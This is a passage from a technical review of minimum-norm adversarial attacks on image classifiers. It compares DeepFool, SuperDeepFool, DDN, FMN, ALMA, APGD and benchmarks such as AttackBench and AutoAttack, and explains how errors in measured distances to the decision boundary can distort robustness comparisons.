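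### Two tests that need no known minimum

A minimal perturbation must end on the decision boundary. Multiplying a perturbation by a factor γ slightly below 1 tests whether it does. A minimal perturbation no longer fools the classifier when shortened, so the fooling rate should collapse as soon as γ drops below 1.

The first version of *Revisiting DeepFool* (Abdollahpourrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports this test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a ResNet-18 with 94 per cent accuracy. The fooling rate fell sharply only near γ = 0.9, so many of DeepFool's perturbations could have been about 10 per cent shorter in the same direction. DeepFool's deliberate 2 per cent enlargement explains only a small part of this excess, so the last step must often land well beyond the boundary.

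The second test measures the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient of the score gap, which is perpendicular to the boundary. A cosine of 1 means that the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, as a minimal perturbation must if the boundary is smooth, and a cosine near 0 means that it runs almost parallel to the boundary. The table gives the cosines and corresponding angles for three CIFAR-10 networks, including WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers.

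| Network | DeepFool | Angle | SuperDeepFool | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 27° | 0.92 | 23° |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 82° | 0.72 | 44° |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 | 78° | 0.80 | 37° |

DeepFool's directions on the two larger networks are poor but far from random. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

The cosine doesn't directly give the size of the error. If the boundary were flat, the minimal perturbation on ResNet-18 would be only 0.14 times as long as DeepFool's, but a real boundary can curve a lot over that distance. The cosines in the table also appear to use the gradient at the attack's endpoint, which may lie beyond the boundary. The group also made a histogram of the ResNet-18 angles after shrinking each perturbation back to the boundary, and DeepFool's cosines still did not cluster near 1.

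The LeNet result helps explain why DeepFool looked so accurate in 2015, when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared it with L-BFGS only on fairly small networks.

### The projection step

SuperDeepFool adds a step that uses the original image to correct the perturbation's direction. It takes this step once DeepFool has reached a point x̃ at the boundary. Let x₀ be the original image, r = x̃ − x₀ the perturbation so far, and w the gradient of the score gap at x̃. Near x̃, the boundary is approximately a flat surface perpendicular to w. The point of that surface nearest to x₀ lies in the direction of w, so it has the form x₀ + tw. It lies on the surface if

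w · (x₀ + tw − x̃) = 0, which gives t = (r · w)/‖w‖₂².

The new perturbation is therefore

r′ = (r · w)w/‖w‖₂²,

which is the component of r along w. Its length is the old length times the cosine of the angle between r and w, so the projection never lengthens the perturbation.

In the earlier example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂² and the input was (0, 1). DeepFool stopped at (−0.2685, 0.5182), where the gradient is (1, 1.036). Projecting the perturbation onto that gradient gives the point (−0.3702, 0.6163), at a distance of 0.533. The minimal distance to the boundary is 0.538, so this point can't be on the boundary, and f there is still 0.0097. One further DeepFool step brings f almost to zero.

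| Stage | Point | Distance | Excess over minimum | Angle to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (−0.2685, 0.5182) | 0.5516 | 2.6% | 15° |
| After one projection and step | (−0.3740, 0.6116) | 0.5392 | 0.26% | 5° |
| After a second projection and step | (−0.3405, 0.5835) | 0.5380 | 0.02% | 1° |
| True minimum | (−0.3478, 0.5898) | 0.5378 | – | 0° |

The points land alternately on either side of the minimum, and each round removes about 70 per cent of the remaining error in position. The rate depends on the product of the boundary's curvature and the distance, and this product is about 0.29 here. If the boundary curved away from the image sharply enough to push the product above 1, the points would not settle at the minimum. The group relies on earlier findings that the boundaries of modern networks have little average curvature near the images.

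The group compared several ways of alternating SuperDeepFool's two kinds of step on a small CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool's median distance was 0.15. One DeepFool step followed by three projections gave 0.14, and one of each gave 0.13. The best version, at 0.10, runs DeepFool until the label changes, projects once and repeats. It probably does best because several projections in a row shorten the perturbation too much and undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary. The group adopted this version and added a final search along the perturbation for the point where the label changes.

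The group proves that repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient or shrink it to zero. It has no proof that combining projections with DeepFool steps converges.

### Searches that reach the wrong boundary

The projection can't help if DeepFool has gone to the wrong part of the boundary. In the earlier one-input example, DeepFool jumped from 0 to 1.75, away from the nearest boundary point. With only one input, every perturbation lies along the gradient, so the projection leaves 1.75 unchanged.

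More inputs don't remove the problem. At the local minimum on the far branch of the earlier hyperbola, f is zero, so DeepFool takes no step. The perturbation already points along the gradient, so the projection doesn't change it either. The perturbation would therefore pass both tests despite its quality gap of about 60 per cent.

With several classes, the search can also end at a class boundary that isn't the closest one. SuperDeepFool projects using the gradient for the class in which DeepFool ended, so it improves the estimate of the distance to that class's boundary even if another is closer. A later round may switch to another class, but the algorithm selects it using the scores and slopes at the current point, which may be misleading.

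### Other minimum-norm attacks

The Carlini-Wagner attack is slow partly because it has to search for the constant c in its penalty. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, depending on the image. Their attack, DDN, doesn't need c because it sets the perturbation's length directly.

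At each iteration, DDN takes a step along the gradient of the loss and then rescales the perturbation to a set length. It changes that length by 5 per cent each time, reducing it if the network misclassifies the current image and increasing it otherwise. The perturbation therefore moves back and forth across the boundary while its direction improves. On MNIST, 100 iterations gave an average distance within 5 per cent of the Carlini-Wagner result, which had taken about 54,000 gradient computations.

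*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) introduced FMN, which extends DDN to other norms. According to Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) in *HO-FMN*, FMN sets only an upper limit on a perturbation's length and follows the gap between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. The limit changes by a smaller percentage as the attack goes on, which allows a finer search near the end.

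FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack of 2019, is closer to DeepFool. It also replaces the network with a linear approximation at each step, but it adds projections that keep the perturbation small while the search stays near the boundary. The standard version needs a gradient for every class, which makes it impractical for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) returned to using a penalty, but their attack, ALMA, adjusts the penalty's weight during a single run. The weight rises while the image keeps its correct label and falls once the label is wrong. Sudden jumps in the weight produced longer perturbations, so ALMA averages it over recent iterations. On one MNIST digit, this reduced the final distance from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also divides the gap between class scores by the gap between the highest and third-highest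 scores, so multiplying every score by 100, as defensive distillation roughly does, has no effect on the attack.

### Distances and costs

Abdollahpoorrostam's group compared all these attacks on several networks. The table gives median L2 distances and the average number of gradient computations per image. The MNIST network was trained to have a provable lower bound on its robustness, while the CIFAR-10 network (WRN-28-10) and the ImageNet network (ResNet-50) were trained in the ordinary way.

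| Attack | MNIST, fooling rate | MNIST, distance | MNIST, gradients | CIFAR-10, distance | CIFAR-10, gradients | ImageNet, distance | ImageNet, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 | 0.26 | 14 | 0.31 | 23 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.63% | – | 90,000 | 0.12 | 90,000 | 0.21 | 82,667 |
| DDN | 99.27% | 1.46 | 1,000 | 0.13 | 100 | 0.17 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 900 |
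| FMN | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 100 | 0.10 | 1,000 |
| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.10 | 100 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 | 0.09 | 25 | 0.09 | 37 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, every attack fooled the network on at least 97 per cent of the images. SuperDeepFool had the shortest median perturbation on both datasets, but only by 0.01, the smallest difference visible in results reported to two decimal places. Its speed advantage is much clearer. On MNIST, ALMA's perturbations were about 8 per cent shorter than SuperDeepFool's but required almost 20 times as many gradient computations.

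The number of iterations also mattered a lot on the MNIST network. Reducing it from 1,000 to 100 lowered FMN's fooling rate from 89 to 67.8 per cent and quadrupled ALMA's median distance. SuperDeepFool doesn't require the user to choose this number in advance. On an ordinary MNIST network, by contrast, all the attacks tested had median distances between 1.34 and 1.37, though DeepFool was not among them.

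DeepFool's median was 2.9 times SuperDeepFool's on CIFAR-10, 3.4 times on ImageNet and 3.9 times on MNIST. On the MNIST network it was 4.2 times ALMA's. DeepFool's medians are at least this many times the true minimum, because the better attacks also give only upper bounds on the minimal distance. If the true median on CIFAR-10 were 0.08 rather than SuperDeepFool's 0.09, DeepFool's would be 3.25 times the minimum. DeepFool's error was far smaller, at 6 per cent, on the small CIFAR-10 networks for which exact distances are known.

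Most of the error comes from the direction of the perturbations. When the group added a search for the boundary along DeepFool's final direction, the CIFAR-10 median fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, still well above SuperDeepFool's 0.09. The same paper also gives a figure of 0.26 for DeepFool on the same architecture, without explaining why it differs from 0.19. If 0.19 is used, DeepFool's median would be about 2.1 times SuperDeepFool's.

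DeepFool's error can also distort comparisons between networks. The group trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area. Max-pooling increased the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool. Most of the apparent gain in robustness arose because DeepFool overestimated the distance by more in the network with max-pooling.

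### Results from other groups

DeepFool had already done poorly on a wide residual network in 2018, when Rony and colleagues attacked a WRN-28-10. Its median distance was 0.424, about 3.5 times the median of 0.122 obtained by taking the shortest perturbation from DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and DDN for each image. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's median exceeded DDN's by only 14 per cent.

In the same tests, DeepFool didn't always trail other attacks on large networks. On Inception V3, an ImageNet network, its median perturbation was 0.266, compared with 0.319 for DDN and 0.398 for Carlini-Wagner. But DDN and Carlini-Wagner were also far behind the best attacks on ImageNet in the later comparison, so beating them doesn't show that DeepFool came close to the minimum.

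Rony and colleagues also independently observed Carlini-Wagner's failure in their ALMA experiments. On an MNIST network trained with the same kind of provable bound, the attack succeeded on only 3 per cent of the digits. Running it for ten times as many iterations barely changed its average success rate over four MNIST networks.

The ALMA experiments also included APGD, a strong competitor missing from the SuperDeepFool comparison. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step sizes automatically, and a binary search over budgets turns it into a minimum-norm attack. Averaged over three networks for each dataset, its median distance was 0.38 on CIFAR-10, equal to ALMA's, and 0.34 on ImageNet, slightly below ALMA's 0.35. It is much slower, requiring more than 5,000 gradient computations per image, but the claim that SuperDeepFool finds the shortest perturbations would be stronger if the group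 had tested against it.

Better settings might also have improved some of the other attacks. Mura and colleagues tuned FMN separately for 12 robust networks and found smaller perturbations than with its original settings. Replacing the plain score gap with a scaled one, similar to ALMA's, often helped. They tested only L-infinity, so their results don't show how much FMN's L2 distances would improve. DDN, ALMA and SuperDeepFool each did well in the paper that introduced it, so an independent ranking such as AttackBench's is better evidence of which attack is best.

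### Training on SuperDeepFool's examples

Abdollahpoorrostam's group also used SuperDeepFool for adversarial training. They trained a WRN-28-10 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs and then on SuperDeepFool's adversarial examples for 60 more. They compared this network with the one that Rony's group had trained on DDN's examples in 2018.

The new network was slightly more accurate on ordinary images, at 90.8 per cent against 89.0. Its mean distance, measured with SuperDeepFool, was 1.06, about 30 per cent more than the DDN-trained network's 0.81. Distances measured with DDN, FAB and ALMA were also clearly larger, so the improvement was not specific to SuperDeepFool. With FMN there was almost no increase, and the means were 1.48 and 1.47. FMN's perturbations were much longer than the other attacks' on both networks, so its measurements are the least reliable.

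The two groups used different settings, so the comparison doesn't show that SuperDeepFool's examples are better for training. Rony's group limited each perturbation to a length of 1 and trained on adversarial examples for 30 epochs. The SuperDeepFool group allowed a length of 2.6 and trained for twice as long. Larger perturbations and longer training could account for some or all of the gain. A fair test would train a network on DDN's examples with the same limit and number of epochs.

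AutoAttack, which uses a fixed budget, gave a less consistent picture. The table shows the robust accuracy of both networks on 1,000 images.

| Budget | DDN-trained | SuperDeepFool-trained |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.3 | 78.1% | 83.1% |
| L2, 0.4 | 73% | 79.7% |
| L2, 0.5 | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| L2, 0.6 | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.1% |

At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the difference is only 0.6 percentage points, or six images, which could easily be due to chance. The new network's accuracy falls by 11.6 points between budgets of 0.4 and 0.5 but by only about 4 between 0.5 and 0.6, so at least one of these figures may be unreliable.

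Other evaluations of the DDN-trained network differ by more than 0.6 points. Rony's group measured a robust accuracy of 67.6 per cent at 0.5 with three attacks, and the FMN paper gives 66.4 per cent as the best evaluation by 2021. Better attacks might lower the SuperDeepFool-trained network's accuracy by a similar amount.

### AutoAttack++

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of APGD, FAB and an attack that uses no gradients. The targeted version of APGD takes the most time. The group replaced it with SuperDeepFool, limited to 10 iterations, to create AutoAttack++, and compared the two suites on six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 budget of 0.5.

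| Network | AutoAttack, robust accuracy | AutoAttack, gradients | AutoAttack++, robust accuracy | AutoAttack++, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 82.3% | 1,259 | 82.1% | 600 |
| R2 | 76.1% | 1,469 | 76.1% | 668 |
| R3 | 63.4% | 1,240 | 62.2% | 432 |
| R4 | 67.6% | 934 | 68.4% | 715 |
| R5 | 66.4% | 846 | 62.5% | 614 |
| R6 | 67.6% | 721 | 63.4% | 511 |

AutoAttack needed 1.3 to 2.9 times as many gradients as AutoAttack++, depending on the network. On R4, AutoAttack++'s estimate of robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher than AutoAttack's, so it missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack had found. A user who replaces the targeted APGD attack may therefore overestimate a network's robustness.

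The results for R5 and R6 are surprising in the other direction. If they are correct, AutoAttack had overestimated the robust accuracy of these networks by about four points. That would be about 40 images in a test on 1,000 samples, but the group reports such a test in which SuperDeepFool and targeted APGD differed on only a handful of the images they fooled. R5's ordinary accuracy of 89.05 per cent and AutoAttack result of 66.4 per cent match those of the DDN-trained network, although the paper cites a different source for R5. If they are the same network, AutoAttack++ reduced its robust accuracy well below the best evaluation known in 2021, and another group should check that result.

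The group also tried keeping all four original attacks and running SuperDeepFool before them. This version was up to twice as fast as AutoAttack because the slower attacks had fewer images left to test. It is the safer choice, since SuperDeepFool can only add to the adversarial examples that the other attacks find.

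## AttackBench and the comparison of attacks without a known minimum

When a network is too large for an exact solver, researchers cannot measure how far an attack's perturbation is from the minimum, but they can compare it with the smallest one anyone has found. *AttackBench* does this for each image by taking the smallest perturbation found by any attack in a large pool and scoring every attack by how close it comes to that size. The size is only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so a high score means that an attack did well compared with the others in the pool, though all of them may still be far from the minimum.

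### From distances to a score

The score uses the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget ε. Each attack's distances give one curve, and the record gives the lowest. The area under a curve, from 0 to a limit ε₀, is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀ and any image that the network already gets wrong counted as 0. The limit ε₀ is the largest distance in the record, which is where the record's curve reaches zero. If ρ is the network's accuracy on unperturbed images, then

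optimality = (ρε₀ − area for the attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the record).

The term ρε₀ is the area for an attack that finds nothing within ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and one that matches the record on every image scores 1. Scionis and colleagues call this score the attack optimality index. The rankings use its average over several networks.

Take three images that the network classifies correctly and two attacks.

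| | Attack A | Attack B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, image 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Distance, image 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Distance, image 3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Area up to ε₀ = 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.6 |
| Optimality | 83% | 92% | 100% |

Attack A's optimality is (1 − 0.667)/(1 − 0.6), or 83 per cent. Attack B's perturbations are longer on average (0.70 against 0.67), but it scores higher because its 1.2 counts as 1.0. The image with the largest recorded distance sets the limit, but how badly an attack does on that image does not affect its score.

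Optimality also depends on the record's largest distance, so it can't be read as a percentage error in distance. Suppose the record's average distance is 1 and its largest is 2. An attack with an optimality of 98 per cent has an average distance of 1.02, or 2 per cent above the record. If the largest distance is 5, the same score corresponds to an average of 1.08, or 8 per cent above the record. A few images far from the boundary can therefore raise every attack's score.

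### How the benchmark runs the attacks

*AttackBench* covers 102 implementations of about 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from code released by the attacks' creators. The developers ran them on five CIFAR-10 networks, using all 10,000 test images, and on four ImageNet networks, using 5,000 images. One network in each group was undefended. All the attacks were untargeted, and nearly all used their default settings.

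Each attack gets 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the class scores, or a backward pass, which computes a gradient. An ordinary attack uses one of each per step, so it can take 1,000 steps. The benchmark counts the queries by wrapping the network in a small program, which leaves the attack's code unchanged. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but can't make progress.

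The wrapper also saves the smallest successful perturbation found during the attack. Some implementations return the perturbation from their last step even if an earlier successful one was smaller, which would otherwise worsen their score.

For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark adds a search over budgets. In L2 the search starts at ε = 1, halves the budget after a success and doubles it after a failure. Once it has both a success and a failure, it bisects the interval between them. If an attack succeeds at 1 and 0.5 but fails at 0.25, the next budget is 0.375. The attack runs ten times, and these runs share the 2,000 queries.

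For ImageNet, the developers left out many implementations that had done poorly on CIFAR-10, which reduced the L2 pool from 42 to nine. With fewer attacks, the smallest perturbation found may be further from the true minimum, so the higher scores on ImageNet don't show that the attacks came closer to the minimum there.

### The rankings

The table gives average optimality on CIFAR-10 for the two best attacks in each norm. L0 is the number of changed input values.

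| Norm | Best attack | Score | Second | Score | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | FMN | 85.3% | σ-zero |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 90.9% | APGD |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% | APGD | 92.9% | DDN |
| L-infinity | APGD, targeted | 97.6% | APGD | 97.5% | APGD, targeted |

σ-zero is an attack designed for L0, and PDPGD updates the perturbation and the weight of its penalty together. The targeted version of APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. APGD did well in three norms although it is a fixed-budget attack, but it can be slow. In L1 on ImageNet, it took three times as long as PDPGD for a slightly higher score.

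Only about two points separate the top five attacks in the L2 ranking. The ranking also depends on the choice of networks, as these scores show.

| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | DDN | FAB | ALMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2% | 98.0% | 96.9% | 98.9% |
| Trained with a proven bound | 57.6% | 88.7% | 86.1% | 82.8% |
| Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | 27.1% | 97.9% | 97.4% | 62.5% |
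| Gradient-masking defence | 0.9% | 83.2% | 1.2% | 37.6% |
| Adversarially trained with extra data | 50.0% | 96.6% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
| Average | 40.6% | 92.9% | 75.4% | 76.0% |

FAB's average is low because the attack failed almost completely on the network with masked gradients. Without that network, its average would be 94.0 per cent, slightly above APGD's 92.9. ALMA had one of the best scores on two of the five networks but an average of only 76 per cent. A researcher testing an ordinary network would learn more from the individual rows than from the average.

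The benchmark is also not fully independent of the attacks it ranks, since its developers include creators of σ-zero, DDN, FMN and ALMA. The developers published their code, and two attacks from other groups, APGD and PDPGD, also rank near the top, so there is no obvious sign of bias. But a neutral group might have chosen other networks or settings.

### DeepFool's place

DeepFool ranks near the bottom. Two of its implementations are among the five worst entries in L2, scoring 40.6 and 32.3 per cent, and it scores 46.8 per cent in L-infinity. This agrees with the SuperDeepFool experiments, in which DeepFool's perturbations on large networks were several times as long as those of better attacks.

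Part of the reason is that DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes. On the undefended network, the original code used only 4 forward and 24 backward passes out of the 2,000 allowed. Optimality doesn't take the number of passes into account, though the benchmark reports the number of queries separately. SuperDeepFool was not in the pool, so *AttackBench* doesn't test the claim that it finds shorter perturbations than DDN or ALMA.

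The scores of attacks that often fail are doubtful. On the undefended network, one library's version of APGD made a single forward pass and computed no gradients. It can't have perturbed anything, and its reported success rate of 5.2 per cent must come from images that the network already misclassified. Its optimality should be 0 by the formula, but the published table gives 66.2 per cent, almost the same as DeepFool's 67.2. DeepFool changed the label of every image on that network, so its score is more credible, but comparisons among the lowest-ranked entries mean little.

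### Different code for the same attack

Implementations of the same attack can differ as much as separate attacks do. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 norm, the original APGD scored 90.9 per cent and the version in the ART library scored about 26. ART's version restarts from five random points at each perturbation budget, while the original starts from one, so ART's version ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets.

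On ImageNet, the original APGD did much worse than the version in AdvLib, a library by two of the benchmark's developers. The original scored 36.2 per cent in L2 and 39.1 in L-infinity, while AdvLib's scored 95.9 and 97.0. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's used a scaled gap between class scores, which probably explains much of the difference. But AdvLib's code isn't always better. Its L2 version of PGD scored 29.4 per cent on the network trained with extra data, compared with 94.9 for another library's version.

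One library's DeepFool implementation could crash with an indexing error when it processed several images at once. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn against using ready-made attacks without checking them, especially where safety or regulation depends on the result.

*AttackBench* ranks attacks as their libraries distribute them, with default settings, and careful tuning could change the order. Mura and colleagues tuned FMN with 32 trial runs per configuration, which took about four and a half minutes for a batch of 128 images. The tuned attack gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD on seven of nine CIFAR-10 networks and on all three ImageNet networks.

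### Sharing queries among attacks

Scionis and colleagues object that this scoring rates each attack alone, although an attack with a mediocre average may succeed on the images where the best one fails. They also object that it gives every attack the same number of queries, although some rarely improve after the first 100 or 200. In July 2026 they proposed dividing one total budget among several minimum-norm attacks and keeping the shortest perturbation for each image.

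Their pool had seven attacks, including a new minimum-norm version of APGD. Attacks that supported it could also restart from random points or aim at particular wrong classes. They ran every variant for up to 1,000 queries on 17 networks and recorded its distances along the way, so they could calculate the score of any combination without running the attacks again.

There are too many combinations to try them all, so they used a greedy method. It starts with no queries assigned. At each step, it compares every increase that fits the remaining budget and selects the one that raises the score most per query. Suppose the current combination scores 95.0 per cent. Giving attack A 100 more queries would raise this to 95.4, and giving attack B 500 more would raise it to 96.5. The method selects A, because A adds 0.4 points per hundred queries and B adds only 0.3. It repeats this until the budget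 runs out or no increase improves the score. Like DeepFool, it never reverses a step, so it may miss the best combination.

The method allocated 6,100 of its 12,000 L2 queries to PDGD (a relative of PDPGD), 3,000 to ALMA and 2,900 to the new APGD. It allocated none to DDN, which is joint first in the *AttackBench* L2 ranking. Presumably the other attacks can also handle the images on which DDN does well.

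The group then tested the combinations on 13 other networks, with 1,000 images for each. It compared them with AutoAttack rather than with the best single attack, so the tests don't show how much an ensemble gains over one attack. The exact distances in UG100 give some idea of that gain, since a pool's average error there was less than half that of its best member. The table gives average optimality on the 13 networks.

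| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| L2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| L-infinity | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

The comparison favours the ensembles, because the record comes from the same pool of attacks as their members. AutoAttack also returns no distances, so the group had to estimate AutoAttack's curve from tests at ten budgets.

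The results are less one-sided for robust accuracy at a fixed budget, which doesn't depend on the pool. In L2, the 12,000-query ensemble gave estimates that were on average 1.5 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack gave 20.3 per cent and the ensemble 15.5, so AutoAttack overestimated robustness by at least 4.8 points. In L-infinity, AutoAttack was better by 0.2 points on average. On one network it gave 32.2 per cent and the ensemble 33.1, so the ensemble missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found.

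A small query budget can be enough to reject a defence, because more queries can only lower a network's robustness curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries lies below the 12,000-query curve of an established one, testing the new defence further can't reverse the estimated order. A higher curve after 4,000 queries is inconclusive, because it may still fall.

### Robust accuracy at a fixed budget

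AutoAttack is the standard test of robust accuracy at one chosen perturbation budget. It drops an image as soon as one of its four attacks succeeds, so in the 2026 tests it needed fewer than 200 queries per image on the weakest networks and more than 7,000 on the most robust. It has no settings to adjust, which makes results from different groups easier to compare.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defended networks on a public leaderboard. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. RobustBench excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation for each input, to keep out defences that only hinder gradient-based attacks. These rules would exclude the multi-resolution defence of 2024, because it adds random noise to every image.

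The leaderboard also flags AutoAttack results that may be unreliable, and it accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. It lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found as the "best known" value. This value is the fixed-budget equivalent of the record in a pool, and a new attack can also lower it.

Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces the table with entries up to 2024. Its leading CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of 71.07 per cent and an ordinary accuracy of 93.27 per cent. Scionis and colleagues didn't test that network in 2026. Among the 20 CIFAR-10 defences they did test with AutoAttack, two shared the highest robust accuracy, 67.8 per cent at a budget of 8/255 (eight brightness steps). Even the best of these defences therefore fail on about three images in ten at that budget.

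A network's robustness rank in one norm is a poor guide to its rank in the others. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 networks by the area under their robustness curves, the network that came first in L-infinity, which had been trained against L-infinity perturbations, came 16th in L2.

### Errors that a whole pool shares

A published score can be interpreted only together with the pool of attacks used to compute it, because adding an attack can change the scores of the others, and even their order. In the three-image example, suppose a new attack C finds distances of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. The record for image 3 falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and the limit ε₀ falls to 0.6, now set by image 2. Attack A's score drops from 83 to 80 per cent and attack B's from 92 to 60, so A overtakes B although neither attack has changed.

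An error shared by all the attacks doesn't show up in the scores. If the true minimal distances in the example were half the recorded ones, every score would stay the same, and an attack with an optimality of 100 per cent would have a quality gap of 100 per cent. Nearly all the attacks in these pools follow gradients, so a network whose gradients lead away from the nearest boundary could lead them all in the wrong direction. The network with masked gradients shows how this might happen. If the pool had contained only DeepFool and FAB, the recorded distances for that network would have been far too large, and at least one of the two attacks would still have scored well.

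Researchers can sometimes detect such an error without knowing the minimum. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, ran APGD on an ImageNet network with an L1 budget of 20, and it fooled the network on 63.5 per cent of the images. When they also prevented any single value from changing by more than 4/255, the success rate rose to 67.25 per cent. Every perturbation allowed under both limits was also allowed under the L1 budget alone, so the first search had missed adversarial examples within that budget. FMN succeeded on 76 per cent without the extra limit, so APGD had missed even more than this test revealed. A search that passes the test can therefore still miss adversarial examples.

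*AttackBench* presents its record as the best available estimate of the true minimum, drawn from far more attacks than earlier comparisons used. A new attack can only bring the record closer to that minimum, and because the benchmark stores every distance, its developers can update the scores without rerunning the old attacks. Scionis and colleagues publish a fixed pool so that later results have a common reference. They accept that their pool, which contains only gradient-based attacks, can't fairly evaluate defences that hide gradients, and they suggest adding attacks that don't need gradients.

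Exact results on small networks partly support this answer. In UG100, the pool's average error was only 2 to 5 per cent. But all the attacks shared that error, and a pool of three did almost as well as the full one, so adding more attacks of the same kind may do little to remove it. UG100 also contains no deep networks.

If the shared error on large networks is similarly small, it would not change DeepFool's low ranking, because DeepFool's distances exceed the record by much more than a few per cent. It could still change the order of DDN and APGD in L2, since their scores are equal to the first decimal place.

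## Studies that rely on measured distances to the boundary

Researchers use distances to the decision boundary to judge which of two networks is more robust, whether a network is equally robust for different groups of people, and how well it will classify new images. For large networks, they estimate these distances with attacks, which overestimate them by an unknown amount. A large error that is the same everywhere may not change a study's conclusion, but a smaller one that varies between the networks or groups being compared can reverse it.

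### When the quality gap matters

If an attack overstates every distance by the same percentage, rankings and ratios stay correct, but robust accuracy at a fixed budget does not. If the percentage differs between two networks, the ratio of their distances is wrong and their ranking may be too. The figures in this table are invented.

| | True distance | Both overstated by 50% | A overstated by 150%, B by 20% |
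|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Network B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| B divided by A | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.72 |

In general, if the attack multiplies A's distance by a and B's by b, the measured ratio of B to A is the true ratio times b/a. The measured ranking is wrong only if the two error factors differ by a larger ratio than the measured distances do. In the last column, A looks 1.39 times as robust as B, but a/b is 2.5/1.2, or 2.08, which is enough to reverse the true order.

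DeepFool's error factor varies between networks. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that its median distance was about 1.25 to 4.4 times SuperDeepFool's, depending on the network. The largest factor is about 3.5 times the smallest, so a twofold difference between two networks measured only with DeepFool could come entirely from DeepFool's error.

Errors that vary at random from image to image do less harm to averages, but they can still put single images in the wrong order. If an attack doubles the measured distance for a random half of the images and is exact for the rest, the average for any large group rises by about 50 per cent, so comparisons between groups remain correct. But if two images have true distances of 0.2 and 0.3 and the attack doubles only the first, the first image wrongly appears farther from the boundary.

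### CaffeNet and GoogLeNet

In the 2015 comparison by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, DeepFool made CaffeNet look more robust than GoogLeNet, with relative distances of 0.0027 and 0.0019. The fast gradient sign method gave the opposite order, with 0.035 and 0.047. Rounding can't explain the reversal, because even allowing for it, the ratio of CaffeNet's distance to GoogLeNet's is between 1.36 and 1.49 for DeepFool and between 0.73 and 0.76 for the fast gradient sign method.

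The two methods measured slightly different quantities. DeepFool's figure is an average over images, while the fast gradient sign figure comes from a single step size and depends mostly on the images that are hard to fool. GoogLeNet could have a shorter average distance but also more images far from the boundary, in which case both rankings would be right.

DeepFool's ranking by average distance is more credible because its perturbations were much shorter, but it could be wrong if the factor by which DeepFool overstated CaffeNet's distance was at least 1.42 times the factor for GoogLeNet. Abdollahpoorrostam's group found a larger discrepancy when it trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling layers. DeepFool's median distance was 4.3 times SuperDeepFool's with the layers and 2.5 times without them, a ratio of 1.7 between the two factors. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet both have max-pooling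 layers, so that cause may not apply to them, but they differ in many other ways.

### The gain from max-pooling

In the max-pooling experiment, the layers increased the distance measured by all six attacks, but by different amounts. On ResNet-18, the increase was 125 per cent with DeepFool and between 21 and 56 per cent with the other five attacks. On MobileNet, a smaller network, it was 86 per cent with DeepFool and 15 to 25 per cent with the others.

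A modest change in distance can make no difference to robust accuracy at one perturbation budget and a large difference at another. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, PGD reduced robust accuracy to zero both with and without pooling. Under AutoAttack at 2/255, the ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 1.1 per cent without pooling and 17.2 per cent with it.

### The gain from adversarial training

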